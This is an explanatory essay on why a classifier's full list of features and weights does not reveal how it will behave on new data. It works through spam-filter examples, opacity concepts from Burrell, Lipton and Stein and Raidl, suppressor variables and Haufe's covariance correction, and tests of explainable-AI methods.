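# Why a list of features and weights does not explain what a machine learning classifier will do on new data

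## What does a classifier's specification contain, and what would it mean to understand it?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts e-mail into spam and legitimate mail, a malware detector sorts files into harmful and harmless ones, and a lender's classifier sorts applicants by whether they are likely to repay. In machine learning, engineers collect examples whose correct category they already know, and a second program works out from those examples how the classifier should decide, so the engineers do not write the rules themselves.

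Training a classifier produces a finite set of numbers. The classifier's owner can print them all, and anyone with the printout can recompute any of its decisions. That person may still be unable to explain why the classifier decides as it does or predict how well it will perform on new inputs.

### A filter small enough to work by hand

Take a spam filter that reads three features. A *feature* is a measured property of the input: here x₁ is 1 if the word "free" occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't, x₂ is the number of links, and x₃ is 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that fixes how the feature enters the calculation. The filter multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b that is the same for every message:

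score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

The classifier labels a message as spam if its *score* is above a *threshold*, here 0. A *linear classifier* is one whose score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Suppose training has set the three weights to 1.2, 0.5 and −2.0 and the constant to −1.0, and a stranger sends a message with the word "free" and three links.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Product |
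| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "free" occurs | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| number of links | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| sender in address book | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| constant | | | −1.0 |
| **Score** | | | **1.7** |

The score is above 0, so the message goes to the spam folder.

The filter's *specification* is everything one needs to repeat that sum: the features and their definitions, the weights, the constant, the threshold, and the instruction to multiply and add. The definitions determine, for example, whether "FREE!!!" counts as the word "free" and whether a link in the signature counts. Without them, someone who has all five numbers cannot reliably repeat the sum.

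The numbers themselves come from a separate program, the *learner*. It starts from some initial weights, goes through the labelled examples, and shifts the weights so as to lower the *loss*, a measure of how far the classifier's answers are from the correct ones. The philosophers Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the most common procedure, gradient descent, which in words comes to this:

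new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The learning rate is a small number that the engineer chooses. After training, the engineer freezes the weights and installs the classifier, and the learner has no further effect on its classifications. The learner used only information about which features occurred with which labels. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines a collection of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it might label every orange object a basketball, and it would still do very well on photographs held back from the same collection.

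A neural network arranges many such weighted sums in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Most of the network's weights therefore apply to intermediate numbers that nobody defined, whereas the spam filter's weights apply to things like links and words.

### Five questions about a fully specified classifier

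Someone who holds the complete specification may want to know quite different things from it.

1. What does the classifier output on this input?
2. Which features decided that output?
3. What change to the input would reverse it?
4. What will it do on next month's inputs?
5. Why did training produce these weights and not others?

Only the output on a given input follows directly. One fills in the values, does the sum and compares it with the threshold.

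It is harder to say which features decided the verdict, even with only three of them. In the worked example, the links have the largest product, but without them the score is still 0.2 and the message is still spam. Without the word "free", the score is 0.5, which is also spam, so either feature would have been enough alone. The address book added nothing to the score, but it is the only feature that could have reversed the verdict by itself, since the score would have been −0.3 if the recipient had known the sender. "Decided" therefore has several reasonable meanings that pick out different features, and one has to choose between them before using the weights to say which features decided the verdict.

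A short program can work out which changes would reverse a linear classifier's verdict, because each feature contributes its weight times its value regardless of the other features. In a neural network, the effect of deleting one word can depend on which other words are present. Finding a change that reverses the verdict then requires searching through combinations of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no feature. The specification also doesn't show which changes a person can make. A spammer can delete the word "free" in a second but cannot easily get into a stranger's address book.

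European law now distinguishes between a specification and an explanation. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked how the assessment had been made. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The firm must describe its procedure so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell a customer how far different data would have changed the result.

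Next month's inputs raise a difficulty of another kind, because part of the answer lies outside the classifier altogether. Write f for the classifier, x for a message and y for its correct category. The specification fixes f completely. The share of messages that the filter will get wrong next month is

error rate = P(f(x) ≠ y), for messages drawn from next month's mail

and next month's mail is not in the specification. *Concept drift* is change over time in the data or in their relation to the correct answer, and it can make a filter worse although none of its weights has moved. *Retraining* means computing the weights anew, or adjusting them, with more recent training data.

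To explain why training produced these weights, we have to look at the learning algorithm and its training examples. The same weight of 0.5 for each link could reflect a lasting habit of spammers or a single campaign that filled the training examples one week.

### Where the difficulty lies

A classifier is *opaque* to someone who has its output, or even its specification, but does not understand why it decides as it does. The notion predates the current interest in machine learning. Paul Humphreys introduced "epistemic opacity" to philosophy in a discussion of computer simulations, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts. He held that a finite human being cannot know all the relevant steps by which a simulation reaches its result. Kathleen Creel later separated three things a person might know about such a program: how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements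 it, and how the program ran on a given occasion, including the hardware and input data. The particular run can matter even for a sum of three products, because two machines that round differently can put a score very close to the threshold on opposite sides of it.

In her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons a classifier can be opaque to the people it affects. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or state hides how its classifier works to protect its business or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since reading code and weights takes training that most people don't have. The third is a mismatch between the way machine learning optimises over very many dimensions at once and the way humans reason and look for meaning. One of her examples of this mismatch was a spam filter with a weight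 for each word.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Dun & Bradstreet's customer faced secrecy, which a court can address. The Court of Justice ruled that a firm claiming trade secrets must disclose the material to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Education can remedy a lack of skill, as can hiring an expert. Neither disclosure nor skill helps with the mismatch. A skilled engineer with the full printout still faces it, so opacity is a problem of understanding as well as access.

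In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a neural network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines in an ordinary course. After training, researchers have a complete description of the network, in the sense that they have every weight and elementary operation and can inspect any intermediate number. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the trained network works. A language model fared little better in tests by Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. It was given all the weights of small image classifiers as text, but often misidentified what they sorted.

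### Following the whole and reading the parts

Whether the engineer understands the classifier depends on what understanding it would enable her to do. Lipton argues that people who call a model "interpretable" have several abilities in mind and seldom say which.

*Simulatability* concerns the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. The three-feature filter easily meets this standard, but a linear filter with 50,000 word features does not, although its formula is no more complicated. Lipton notes that "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, but that human capacity is so limited that it leaves little room for disagreement. He also notes that a large model can take little work to use. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, may have thousands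 of branches while any single input passes through only a dozen of them. A person could then follow how the tree reaches each verdict without understanding the tree as a whole.

*Decomposability* requires each part of a model, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. A weight in a linear classifier seems to show how strongly its feature is associated with the category. This interpretation requires features that people can understand, but engineers often get good results from linear models only by using elaborate features that people can't. Even with understandable features, the interpretation is fragile because a feature's weight can change with the other features in the model. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

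So a linear classifier can lose simulatability if it has too many features, and decomposability if its features are obscure. Lipton concludes that linear models are not in general more interpretable than deep neural networks. This is a sound warning against assuming that every linear model is interpretable, but it does not apply to a short linear classifier with plain features, which has both properties. Lipton distinguishes these properties from *post hoc explanation*, which gives reasons for an output afterwards, for instance by pointing to similar cases, without necessarily showing how the model works. People mostly explain themselves this way, and he warns that such explanations can be plausible but wrong.

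Stein and Raidl use a more demanding idea of understanding than stepping through a calculation, which a pocket calculator can do. In their account, which draws on the philosophy of simulation, a person has *pragmatic understanding* of a system if she can recognise the characteristic consequences of its description without exact calculation, and can intervene in it successfully. They apply this to training, but it fits the finished classifier just as well. Someone who understands the three-feature filter can say, before seeing any mail, that a known sender gets through unless the message contains many links. Blocking a known sender takes four links if the message contains the word "free" and seven if it doesn't. With 50,000 weights, almost nobody can make many such statements with confidence, and this is the ability that matters most for future inputs.

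### Opacity of inference, opacity of training

Understanding what a classifier does with its weights is different from understanding how training produced them. A classifier has *inference opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot explain why, in general, a given input leads to a given output, and *training opacity* when they cannot explain how its weights resulted from its training data.

Either can occur without the other, even among linear classifiers. Naive Bayes, an old method for building spam filters, sets each word's weight by counting. The weight is usually the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so a word ten times as frequent in spam gets a weight of about 2.3. A person can trace any of 100,000 weights back to two counts and still be unable to grasp how they all combine to classify a long message.

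The perceptron, a learning algorithm from the 1950s, shows the reverse. It changes its weights only when it misclassifies an example. Suppose a spam filter reads just two words, "free" and "winner". Both weights start at 0, and a message counts as spam if its score is above 0. Whenever a spam message scores 0 or less, the perceptron adds 1 to the weight of each word in the message. It learns from two spam messages, one containing only "free" and the other containing both words.

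- If the message with "free" comes first, the weight of "free" rises to 1. The other message now scores 1, which is correct, so nothing changes. The final weights are 1 for "free" and 0 for "winner".
- If the message with both words comes first, both weights rise to 1, and the remaining message is already right. The final weights are 1 and 1.

One filter classifies a new message containing only "winner" as legitimate, and the other classifies it as spam. The inference is easy to follow in both filters, but without a record of the order of the training examples, nobody can explain why "winner" has the weight it has.

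Stein and Raidl's own term, *learning opacity*, is broader than training opacity. It means not understanding how the weights change during training or the phenomena that appear along the way, such as how fast training settles, or "grokking", in which a network that has long since memorised its training examples begins to do well on new ones. They contrast this with *prediction opacity*, which is not knowing what real-world patterns the finished classifier encodes. Their main point is that a researcher who has the learner's code, its settings and all the data, and can watch every step, often still cannot anticipate the outcome. This seems to conflict slightly with Lillicrap and Kording's remark that people understand the training code far better than its product. The two claims are compatible if understanding the code means knowing the rule for each step, which is much less than being able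 to predict the result of millions of steps.

Stein and Raidl name three causes. The first is sensitivity to the initial weights. In a 2010 experiment they cite, test errors differed by up to 12% between two ways of drawing the random starting weights, and in another, from 2015, a network converged under one scheme but not the other. The second is feedback. The slope that determines how one weight moves depends on the current values of all the others, so each step affects the next. Researchers have found no tractable theory of the whole path for realistic networks, so they have to run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual risks of statistical inference. The third is sensitivity to the training data and their order. In 2017 work by Koh and Liang, a change to a single training image, too small for the eye to see, reversed the resulting network's classification of 16 of 30 test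 images.

The evidence on initial weights is the weakest of these. Both experiments come from papers that proposed better ways to choose those weights, and practitioners have widely adopted these methods, so part of that difficulty is now manageable. The evidence on training data is harder to dismiss, because nobody could have predicted the effect by looking at the image.

Stein and Raidl suspect that a similar analysis would hold for learners other than neural networks. For many linear classifiers, it would hold only in part. Lipton notes that training a linear model can be proven to converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. The perceptron has no such guarantee, but a learner that does will reach the same weights from any starting point and with the examples in any order, provided that it runs until it converges. The weights still depend on the examples themselves,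 so training on a different month's mail would produce a different solution.

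## What can be read from the word weights of a spam filter?

Burrell illustrated the mismatch between machine optimisation and human reasoning with a spam filter small enough to print out. It is a linear classifier with words as features, taken from an exercise in Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. Students get the code and data, and Burrell was able to work with both, so what she still found hard to explain could not be due to secrecy or lack of skill.

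### From a message to 1,899 features

*Programming Exercise 6*, the handout for the exercise, sets out how the program prepares a message. It ignores the headers and keeps only the body. It puts everything in lower case, strips out formatting code, and replaces every web address with "httpaddr", every number with "number" and every dollar sign with "dollar". Then it cuts words down to their stems, so that "discounted" and "discounting" both become "discount" and "please" becomes "pleas". Finally it looks up each stem in a vocabulary of 1,899, which covers the words that occur at least 100 times in the collection. Each vocabulary word is a feature with the value 1 if it occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't, so the calculation is short:

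score = constant + sum of the weights of all vocabulary words that occur in the message

Engineers call this representation a *bag of words*, because it keeps the words and discards their order. The invented messages "Please send the money, I will not visit" and "I will not send the money, please visit" contain the same eight words, so this filter must give them the same score, whatever its weights are. A word that occurs twenty times in a message counts the same as if it occurred once. The word "our" also counts the same in "our prices" as in "our daughter", so the filter can tell these phrases apart only by the words "prices" and "daughter".

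Small differences in how an e-mail is prepared change which vocabulary words are found in it. The handout's sample e-mail contains 45 of them. *Spam Classification* (2018), a blog post that repeats the exercise in another programming language, found only 43 in the same e-mail. One of the words it missed was "this", because the vocabulary lists the word as "thi" and the blogger's stemming program didn't shorten it.

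The learner is a linear *support vector machine*. It looks for weights that put spam and legitimate messages on opposite sides of the threshold with as wide a gap as possible. The engineer chooses how heavily it penalises messages on the wrong side. After training on 4,000 messages, the handout's filter correctly classifies about 98.5% of another 1,000 from the same collection.

### The top of the list

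Burrell printed the words with the largest positive weights. The blog post gives its own weights for the same words.

| Stem | Burrell | *Spam Classification* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| our | 0.500810 | 0.500614 |
| click | 0.464474 | 0.465916 |
| visit | 0.369730 | 0.367710 |
| dollar | 0.323674 | 0.323632 |
| will | 0.264766 | 0.269724 |
| pleas | 0.259571 | 0.261169 |

No pair differs by more than 0.005. The filter therefore seems much less sensitive to starting weights than the neural networks Stein and Raidl describe, and someone who repeats the training can expect much the same list. The classifications are slightly less stable. The blogger's filter got 98.9% of the 1,000 test messages right, about four more messages than the handout's, so the two filters classified at least a few messages differently even though their top words were nearly identical.

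Some of the words are predictable, such as "click", "guarantee", "remove" and "price". It is less obvious why "our" comes first, or why "will" is on the list at all. The list also has entries such as "basenumb", which ranks sixth in the handout. Burrell took it to stand for any number, but a number on its own becomes "number", which is a separate entry in the vocabulary. In the handout's sample e-mail, the program turns "EC2", the name of an Amazon service, into "ecnumb", so "basenumb" is probably what remains of "base64", a method of encoding files and text for e-mail. If so, the sixth-largest weight relates to how a message was encoded, and Burrell misread the feature despite reading carefully and having the whole list.

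The list does show how much the word "Nigeria" can affect the filter's verdict. One might suspect the filter of penalising the word, because advance-fee scams, in which a stranger promises a fortune to anyone who will first help with a smaller payment, have long been associated with the country. Burrell found that its weight was −0.001861. Because the filter is linear and counts each word once, adding or deleting "Nigeria" in any future message can reverse the verdict only if the score is already within 0.002 of the threshold. The minus sign probably means nothing, since the weight of "will" differed between the two training runs by more than twice the size of this weight.

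That finding about future inputs comes directly from the weights, but it is narrow. People who write from Nigeria may use other words that carry large weights, so the filter could misjudge their mail more often than other people's even with no penalty on the country's name. To find out, someone would have to run a sample of their legitimate messages through the filter and count the mistakes.

The weight of "visit" is harder to interpret. The exercise takes its messages from a collection released by SpamAssassin, an open-source spam-filtering project that began assembling it in 2002. About 31% of the 6,047 messages are spam, and the legitimate ones came from public forums, newsletters and the compiler's own correspondence. Spammers in those years may have kept writing "visit our website", or the people on those forums may have rarely used the word. Either could produce a weight of 0.37, and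 one would have to read the messages to tell which. The word "visitor" is not in the vocabulary, so it adds nothing to a message's score.

### Two e-mails and a sum

Burrell then ran an advance-fee scam through the filter, which flagged it as spam. When she removed the mentions of money and the word "please", the filter let it through. A person would still recognise the scam by its story, but the filter has no feature for the story. If the only money word the filter counted was "dollar", her edit lowered the score by 0.583, so the original score was at most 0.583 above the threshold. A scam that scored 1 above the threshold would still be flagged after the same edit.

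She also tried a sincere message from a friend that had some of the same traits as the scam, and the filter correctly let it through. The two e-mails illustrate that a reader who has noticed a message's suspicious traits and knows which words have the largest weights still can't tell whether the filter will let it through without adding up the weights of all its words. Two e-mails can't establish how often the filter is right, but its test results suggest that it usually is, at least on mail from the same collection.

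Suppose, for example, that a message contains "visit", "dollar", "will" and "please", whose weights in Burrell's list add up to 1.218, and thirty other words that each have a weight of −0.05. For simplicity, suppose also that the constant is 0.

score = 1.218 − (30 × 0.05) = 1.218 − 1.5 = −0.282

The score is below the threshold of 0, so the filter passes the message, even though every word in it from the list of the ten most important words points to spam. With only 24 of the mild words, the score would be 0.018 and the filter would flag the message. The result therefore depends on how many mild words the sender used, and none of them would appear on that list.

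The handout prints the fifteen words with the highest weights and says that an e-mail with words such as "guarantee" and "price" is likely to count as spam. This is reasonable as a remark about the average message in the collection, but the list can mislead about a particular message for two reasons. First, it leaves out all the negative weights, which are the reason most legitimate mail gets through. Second, it has no natural cutoff. In the blogger's run, the tenth weight is 0.261, the eleventh is 0.257, and the fifteenth is still about half the size of the first. A reader who sees ten words may suppose that the other 1,889 hardly matter. Most of them may not matter individually, but a message can contain dozens of them, and their weights add up.

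Simple rules might summarize the filter better than its ten largest weights. A programming course at École Polytechnique, which uses a spam dataset of the same size, suggests rules of the form "if a message has so many words from this list, it is spam 95% of the time", but notes that deducing them from 1,899 dimensions is not easy. Such a rule would also be a second, cruder classifier, and it would classify some messages differently from the filter.

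### Is a teaching filter a fair example?

Burrell concluded that the filter remains opaque even when its weights can be inspected, because people don't reason by summing many small associations. A critic could object that her example was artificial, since the exercise ignores the sender and uses a smaller vocabulary than the 10,000 to 50,000 words its handout describes as practical. The messages were also more than ten years old when she wrote. SpamAssassin advises against using spam older than six months to set its filter's scores, because spammers change their techniques.

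The teaching exercise is old and small, but this mostly strengthens the argument. An expert who can't anticipate the effect of 1,899 weights won't do better with 50,000. The choice of features is a more serious problem. According to *Learning Spam*, a 2003 conference paper, the SpamAssassin filter of that time was also a weighted sum, but people had written its features by hand. Its published list includes "Incorporates a tracking ID number" and "Weird repeated double-quotation marks". A user can guess why somebody added each of these. A deployed filter could therefore be easier to read than the teaching exercise, even though it does more.

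The scores were still hard to read because SpamAssassin gives each test four of them, depending on which other parts of the filter the administrator has switched on. The same tracking number adds 1.825 points when the filter uses only its local tests, but 0.555 when network lookups and a learned word classifier are also running. As with the vaccination weight in Lipton's example, no single number in the list shows how suspicious a tracking number is.

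I would therefore limit Burrell's conclusion to what her example supports.

A long sum can still be hard to predict when the formula is simple and the features are plain, whether those features are words or hand-written tests. Some deployed filters may be easier to interpret than the one in her example, because the people who build a filter can choose meaningful features.

### Filters in use now

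Rspamd, an open-source filter for mail servers, still adds up scores from named tests, and an administrator can look up each test and its score. The tests keep changing. For example, Rspamd (2026) announced detection of multi-currency wallets in an October release. But some of the tests can now be classifiers themselves.

One of these is a neural network. According to Rspamd's *Neural network module*, the network takes the results of the named tests as its inputs and learns from earlier messages which combinations indicate spam. Its verdict is added to the total as a single item, with a weight of 3.0 in the sample configuration. The administrator can read the 3.0 but cannot tell from it which combination of tests led to the verdict. After a set number of training rounds, Rspamd discards the network and trains a new one, but the entry in the list stays the same. Since version 3.13, the network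 can also take *embeddings* as inputs. These are lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and the individual numbers generally have no names to look up.

Another optional part of Rspamd uses a language model. Rspamd sends it the text, the subject, the displayed sender and the links, and prompts it for the probability that the message is spam. The model receives the words in order, unlike a bag of words, so it could in principle respond to the story of an advance-fee scam. Its answer does not come from a list of word weights. The administrator can have the model's stated reason added to the message, but this text is untrusted input, according to Rspamd, and a post hoc explanation in Lipton's sense. Both the neural network and the language model are off by default, and an administrator who leaves them off keeps a filter whose tests can all be listed.

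Google (2023) announced that Gmail's spam classifier now uses RETVec, a *vectorizer*, or program that turns text into numbers for a classifier. Google built it to withstand tricks such as invisible characters and letters swapped for lookalikes, which defeat a filter that looks words up in a vocabulary. In a statement quoted in iDrop News' *Gmail’s Spam Filtering Just Got a Whole Lot Better*, Google credits the change with a 38% improvement in spam detection and a 19.4% drop in false positives. If Google's own measurements are right, Gmail gained accuracy by moving to features that are harder to list than words.

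Much of what Gmail considers isn't in the text of the message. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* names the sender's IP address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and whether users mark messages as spam. One can list these features by name, but their values depend on records outside the message, and those records change. In 2006, a user reported that 41 legitimate messages in the SpamAssassin collection contained a web address that was now on a blocklist. The domain had apparently changed hands. The messages had not changed, but a filter that consulted the blocklist would have scored them differently.

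A recent American dispute resembles Burrell's question about "Nigeria". In August 2025, Federal Trade Commission chairman Ferguson (2025) wrote to Google's parent company about reports that Gmail was sending Republican fundraising e-mails to spam while letting similar Democratic ones through. Google replied, according to PYMNTS, that its filters use objective signals such as users' spam reports and apply them regardless of ideology. Krebs on Security (2025) asked people who run *spamtraps*, addresses set up only to catch unsolicited mail. They said that e-mails from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, reached their traps far more often than those from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue, and that the content of the messages did not affect their blocklists.

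The spamtrap figures offer a plausible non-political reason for the difference, but they come from outside Gmail and can't show what its filter did. Burrell could answer her question by looking up one number. If Google published the corresponding number, a weight for links to WinRed, a large value would confirm that the filter penalises those links. But either users' spam reports or a political preference could have produced that weight, and an investigator would need the records from which Google computed it to tell which.

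## Why can a feature with a large weight be unrelated to what is being detected?

A classifier can give a feature weight because the feature is evidence about the category or because it cancels noise in another feature, and you can't tell which from the weight. A feature that cancels noise but is itself unrelated to the category is called a *suppressor variable*.

The standard example comes from brain research. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned against reading weights as a map of the brain. Suppose a linear classifier uses two electrodes to detect whether a person is imagining moving their right or left hand. The brain signal, s, is 1 for the right hand and −1 for the left. The first electrode picks up both s and the heartbeat, d, while the second picks up only d.

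x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Leaving out the constant, the score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d

The heartbeat is unrelated to the hands, so the best weights remove it, which requires w₁ + w₂ = 0. Weights of (1, −1) do this and make the score exactly s. The second electrode has as large a weight as the first, even though someone with only its readings could do no better than guess.

The uninformative feature can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the two categories differ in their average on x₁ but not on x₂, and noise that pushes x₁ up tends to push x₂ down. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. From the variances in the example, one can work out that x₁ alone would misclassify about 7% of cases and the two features together about 1%, so the weight on x₂ is no mistake. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in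 the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a general formula for a pair of features like this:

w₂ / w₁ = −(correlation of the noise in x₁ and x₂) × (spread of the noise in x₁ / spread of the noise in x₂)

Here the correlation is about −0.77 and the noise in x₁ has about 2.6 times the spread, so the formula gives 2. x₂ reveals nothing about the category, but the formula does not measure that.

A spam filter could acquire a suppressor in the same way. Suppose mailing lists add a footer to every message, and the number of links in the footer is unrelated to whether the message is spam. A filter that uses both the total number of links and the number in the footer would be more accurate if it subtracted the second from the first. The number of footer links would then get a large negative weight, and someone reading the list of weights might conclude that having many links in the footer is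 a sign of legitimate mail.

### When the second electrode comes loose

The weights (1, −1) work only while the second electrode records the same heartbeat as the first. Suppose d is 3, and the second electrode comes loose and reads 0.

| Imagined hand | s | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| left | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| right, electrode loose | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
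| left, electrode loose | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0, the classifier now mistakes the left hand for the right, though the weights are the same and the brain signal is as clear as before. A stronger heartbeat would not have caused an error, because the scores would still be 1 and −1 if d rose to 30 on both electrodes.

If x₂ is stuck at 0, the score is just x₁, so the classifier does as well as it would without the second electrode. It would do worse if the electrode picked up an unrelated disturbance e instead, because the score would become s + d − e, which contains two kinds of noise. Predicting how the classifier will perform next month therefore requires knowing whether x₂ will still track the noise in x₁.

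### Finding out which feature is informative

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction that uses the data as well as the weights. It relies on *covariance*, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Covariance is positive if the quantities tend to rise together and zero if they are independent. A covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of features, with each feature's variance on the diagonal.

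Suppose that s and d are independent, that s has variance 1, and that d has variance v. Then x₁ has variance 1 + v, x₂ has variance v, and their covariance is v, because d is all they share. Multiplying the matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives

first feature: (1 + v) × 1 + v × (−1) = 1

second feature: v × 1 + v × (−1) = 0

The corrected weights are (1, 0), which correctly show where the brain signal is. If s had variance 4, the result would be (4, 0), with the same proportions. The full version of the correction also divides by the variance of the score, which returns the result to (1, 0).

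The multiplication works because it gives the covariance of each feature with the score. One can find these covariances without writing out the matrix by running the training examples through the classifier and measuring how each feature varies with the score.

The correction can also fix a misleading sign. Suppose the second electrode picks up half of the brain signal, so that x₂ = d + 0.5s. The best weights are then (2, −2), since 2(s + d) − 2(d + 0.5s) = s. The second reading tends to be higher when the person imagines moving the right hand, yet its weight is negative. Its covariance with the score is 0.5, which has the correct sign.

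The same doubts apply to the weights in Burrell's spam filter. Some of the weight of "visit" may be there to offset other words. The weight of "Nigeria" may be tiny because words that occur alongside it have taken up the weight, so we can't conclude that "Nigeria" was equally common in spam and legitimate mail.

The same weights can also mean different things in different data. If x₁ and x₂ were independent and each had variance 1, the correction would leave (1, −1) unchanged, and both features would be equally informative. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that even simple models can't be interpreted unambiguously unless we know how their training data arose. When features are uncorrelated, the correction only multiplies each weight by its feature's variance, so zero weights stay zero, signs stay the same, and the usual way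 of reading a list of weights is safe.

### How often do the weights mislead?

Haufe and colleagues tried the correction on 100 simulated data sets, each with 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a strong distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. Three versions of a linear classifier all gave large weights to the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Those weights were stable from one data set to the next, so repeating the training would not have revealed the problem. The correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern ranged from 0.44 to 0.76 across the three versions, and rose to between 0.96 and 0.99 after the correction.

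One of the three versions used a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, which produces short lists of features that people often regard as easier to interpret. Its list still included the upper right corner because dropping it would have reduced accuracy.

In the simulation, the covariance between each sensor's reading and the correct category, computed without using a classifier, recovered the pattern about as well as the corrected weights did. Someone who only wants to know which features carry information can therefore get much of the answer from labelled data. The correction adds a link to a particular classifier, since it uses that classifier's score.

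The distractor made up 60% of the simulated data and the signal only 10%. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the original examples had unusually weak signals. They took a recording from electrodes inside the skull of a patient with epilepsy, added artificial signals of varying strength to some of the 38 usable channels, and trained two kinds of linear classifier. Channels without an added signal seldom ranked among the ten with the largest weights, and never did when the added signals were strong.

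This is good evidence that suppressors need not dominate a list of weights, though it comes from the background activity of a single patient. It is less useful to someone with a new list, because Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say it is not straightforward to tell whether a given problem is one of the safe cases.

### Two words that always occurred together

Noise is not the only reason a weight can mislead. Suppose that in a filter's training messages the words "click" and "here" always occurred together, so that x₁ and x₂ were identical. The score then depends only on the sum of their weights:

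w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁

The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) each add up to 1, so any given training message gets the same score from all three. With a constant of −0.5, the three filters compare as follows.

| Words in the message | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (5, −4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| only "click" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| only "here" | −0.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |

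These filters give the same results on messages like the training messages, but they disagree when a message contains only one of the two words. A reader of the first list would think that "here" is irrelevant, and a reader of the third would think that it is strong evidence of legitimate mail, although in training "here" was exactly as typical of spam as "click".

The data do not determine which of these weights the learner ends up with. Because the two features are identical, plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so any difference between the initial weights remains at the end of training. A learner that penalises the squares of the weights, as a support vector machine does, would split the weight equally. That avoids the extreme case of (5, −4), but the equal split results from the engineer's choice of penalty and not from the messages, which contain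 no evidence about what either word means on its own.

Haufe's correction doesn't help here. Each word has the same covariance with the score in all three filters, so all three get the same corrected weights, with "click" and "here" equal. These weights accurately describe the training messages, but the one difference between the filters that matters for new messages appears only in the original weights.

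Real features are rarely exact duplicates. When two features are very similar, the few training examples in which they differ determine how the weight is divided between them, so a handful of odd messages can greatly change both weights.

### Kilobytes and bytes

The size of a weight also depends on the units of its feature. If a filter measures message size in kilobytes and gives it a weight of 0.5, the same filter measuring it in bytes needs a weight of 0.0005 to produce the same scores. This change of units may move message size from the top of the list of weights to the bottom.

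Burrell's filter avoids this problem because each of its features is 0 or 1. The three-feature filter at the start of the report doesn't, because a weight per link and a weight for the presence of a word are not directly comparable. Engineers often solve this by *standardising* the features, which means dividing each by its standard deviation in the training data. Each weight then gives the change in score for a typical variation in its feature.

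Standardising makes weights easier to compare, but it does not remove suppressors. If the heartbeat has a variance of 9, the standardised weights of the two electrodes are about 3.2 and −3. The comparison also depends on the training data, because the same filter would have different standardised weights if message sizes had varied more that month.

The covariance correction also depends on a feature's units. Switching from kilobytes to bytes divides the weight by 1,000 but multiplies the feature's covariance with the score by 1,000. Only a corrected weight of zero means the same thing in any units. Haufe and colleagues didn't have this problem because their sensors all measured in the same units. One could use correlations, which have no units, but noise in a feature lowers its correlation with the category even when the signal is fully present. In the 64-sensor simulation, correlations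 with the category matched the true pattern less well than covariances did, at 0.87.

### Explanation software credits suppressors too

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested whether software for explaining classifiers catches these problems. "XAI" stands for explainable AI. Many of the methods they tested use *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its share in one particular output. Others rate features for a classifier as a whole.

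Each of the 100 generated data sets contained 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels, built the same way as the simulated sensors, with the signal only in the left half and a distractor across the top. A feature counted as important only if it was statistically associated with the correct category, so rating any pixel in the right half as important was an error. At the strongest signal level, the linear classifiers were almost always right. Most of the popular explanation methods still rated the upper right corner as important, and some rated it above the lower left, where the signal was free of the distractor.

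The researchers scored each method by the chance that it assigns more importance to a random pixel with signal than to a random pixel without signal. Guessing would score 0.5. LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around one input, levelled off at about 0.6, and so did a method that shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much worse the model performs. Haufe's correction and a few related methods came close to 1.

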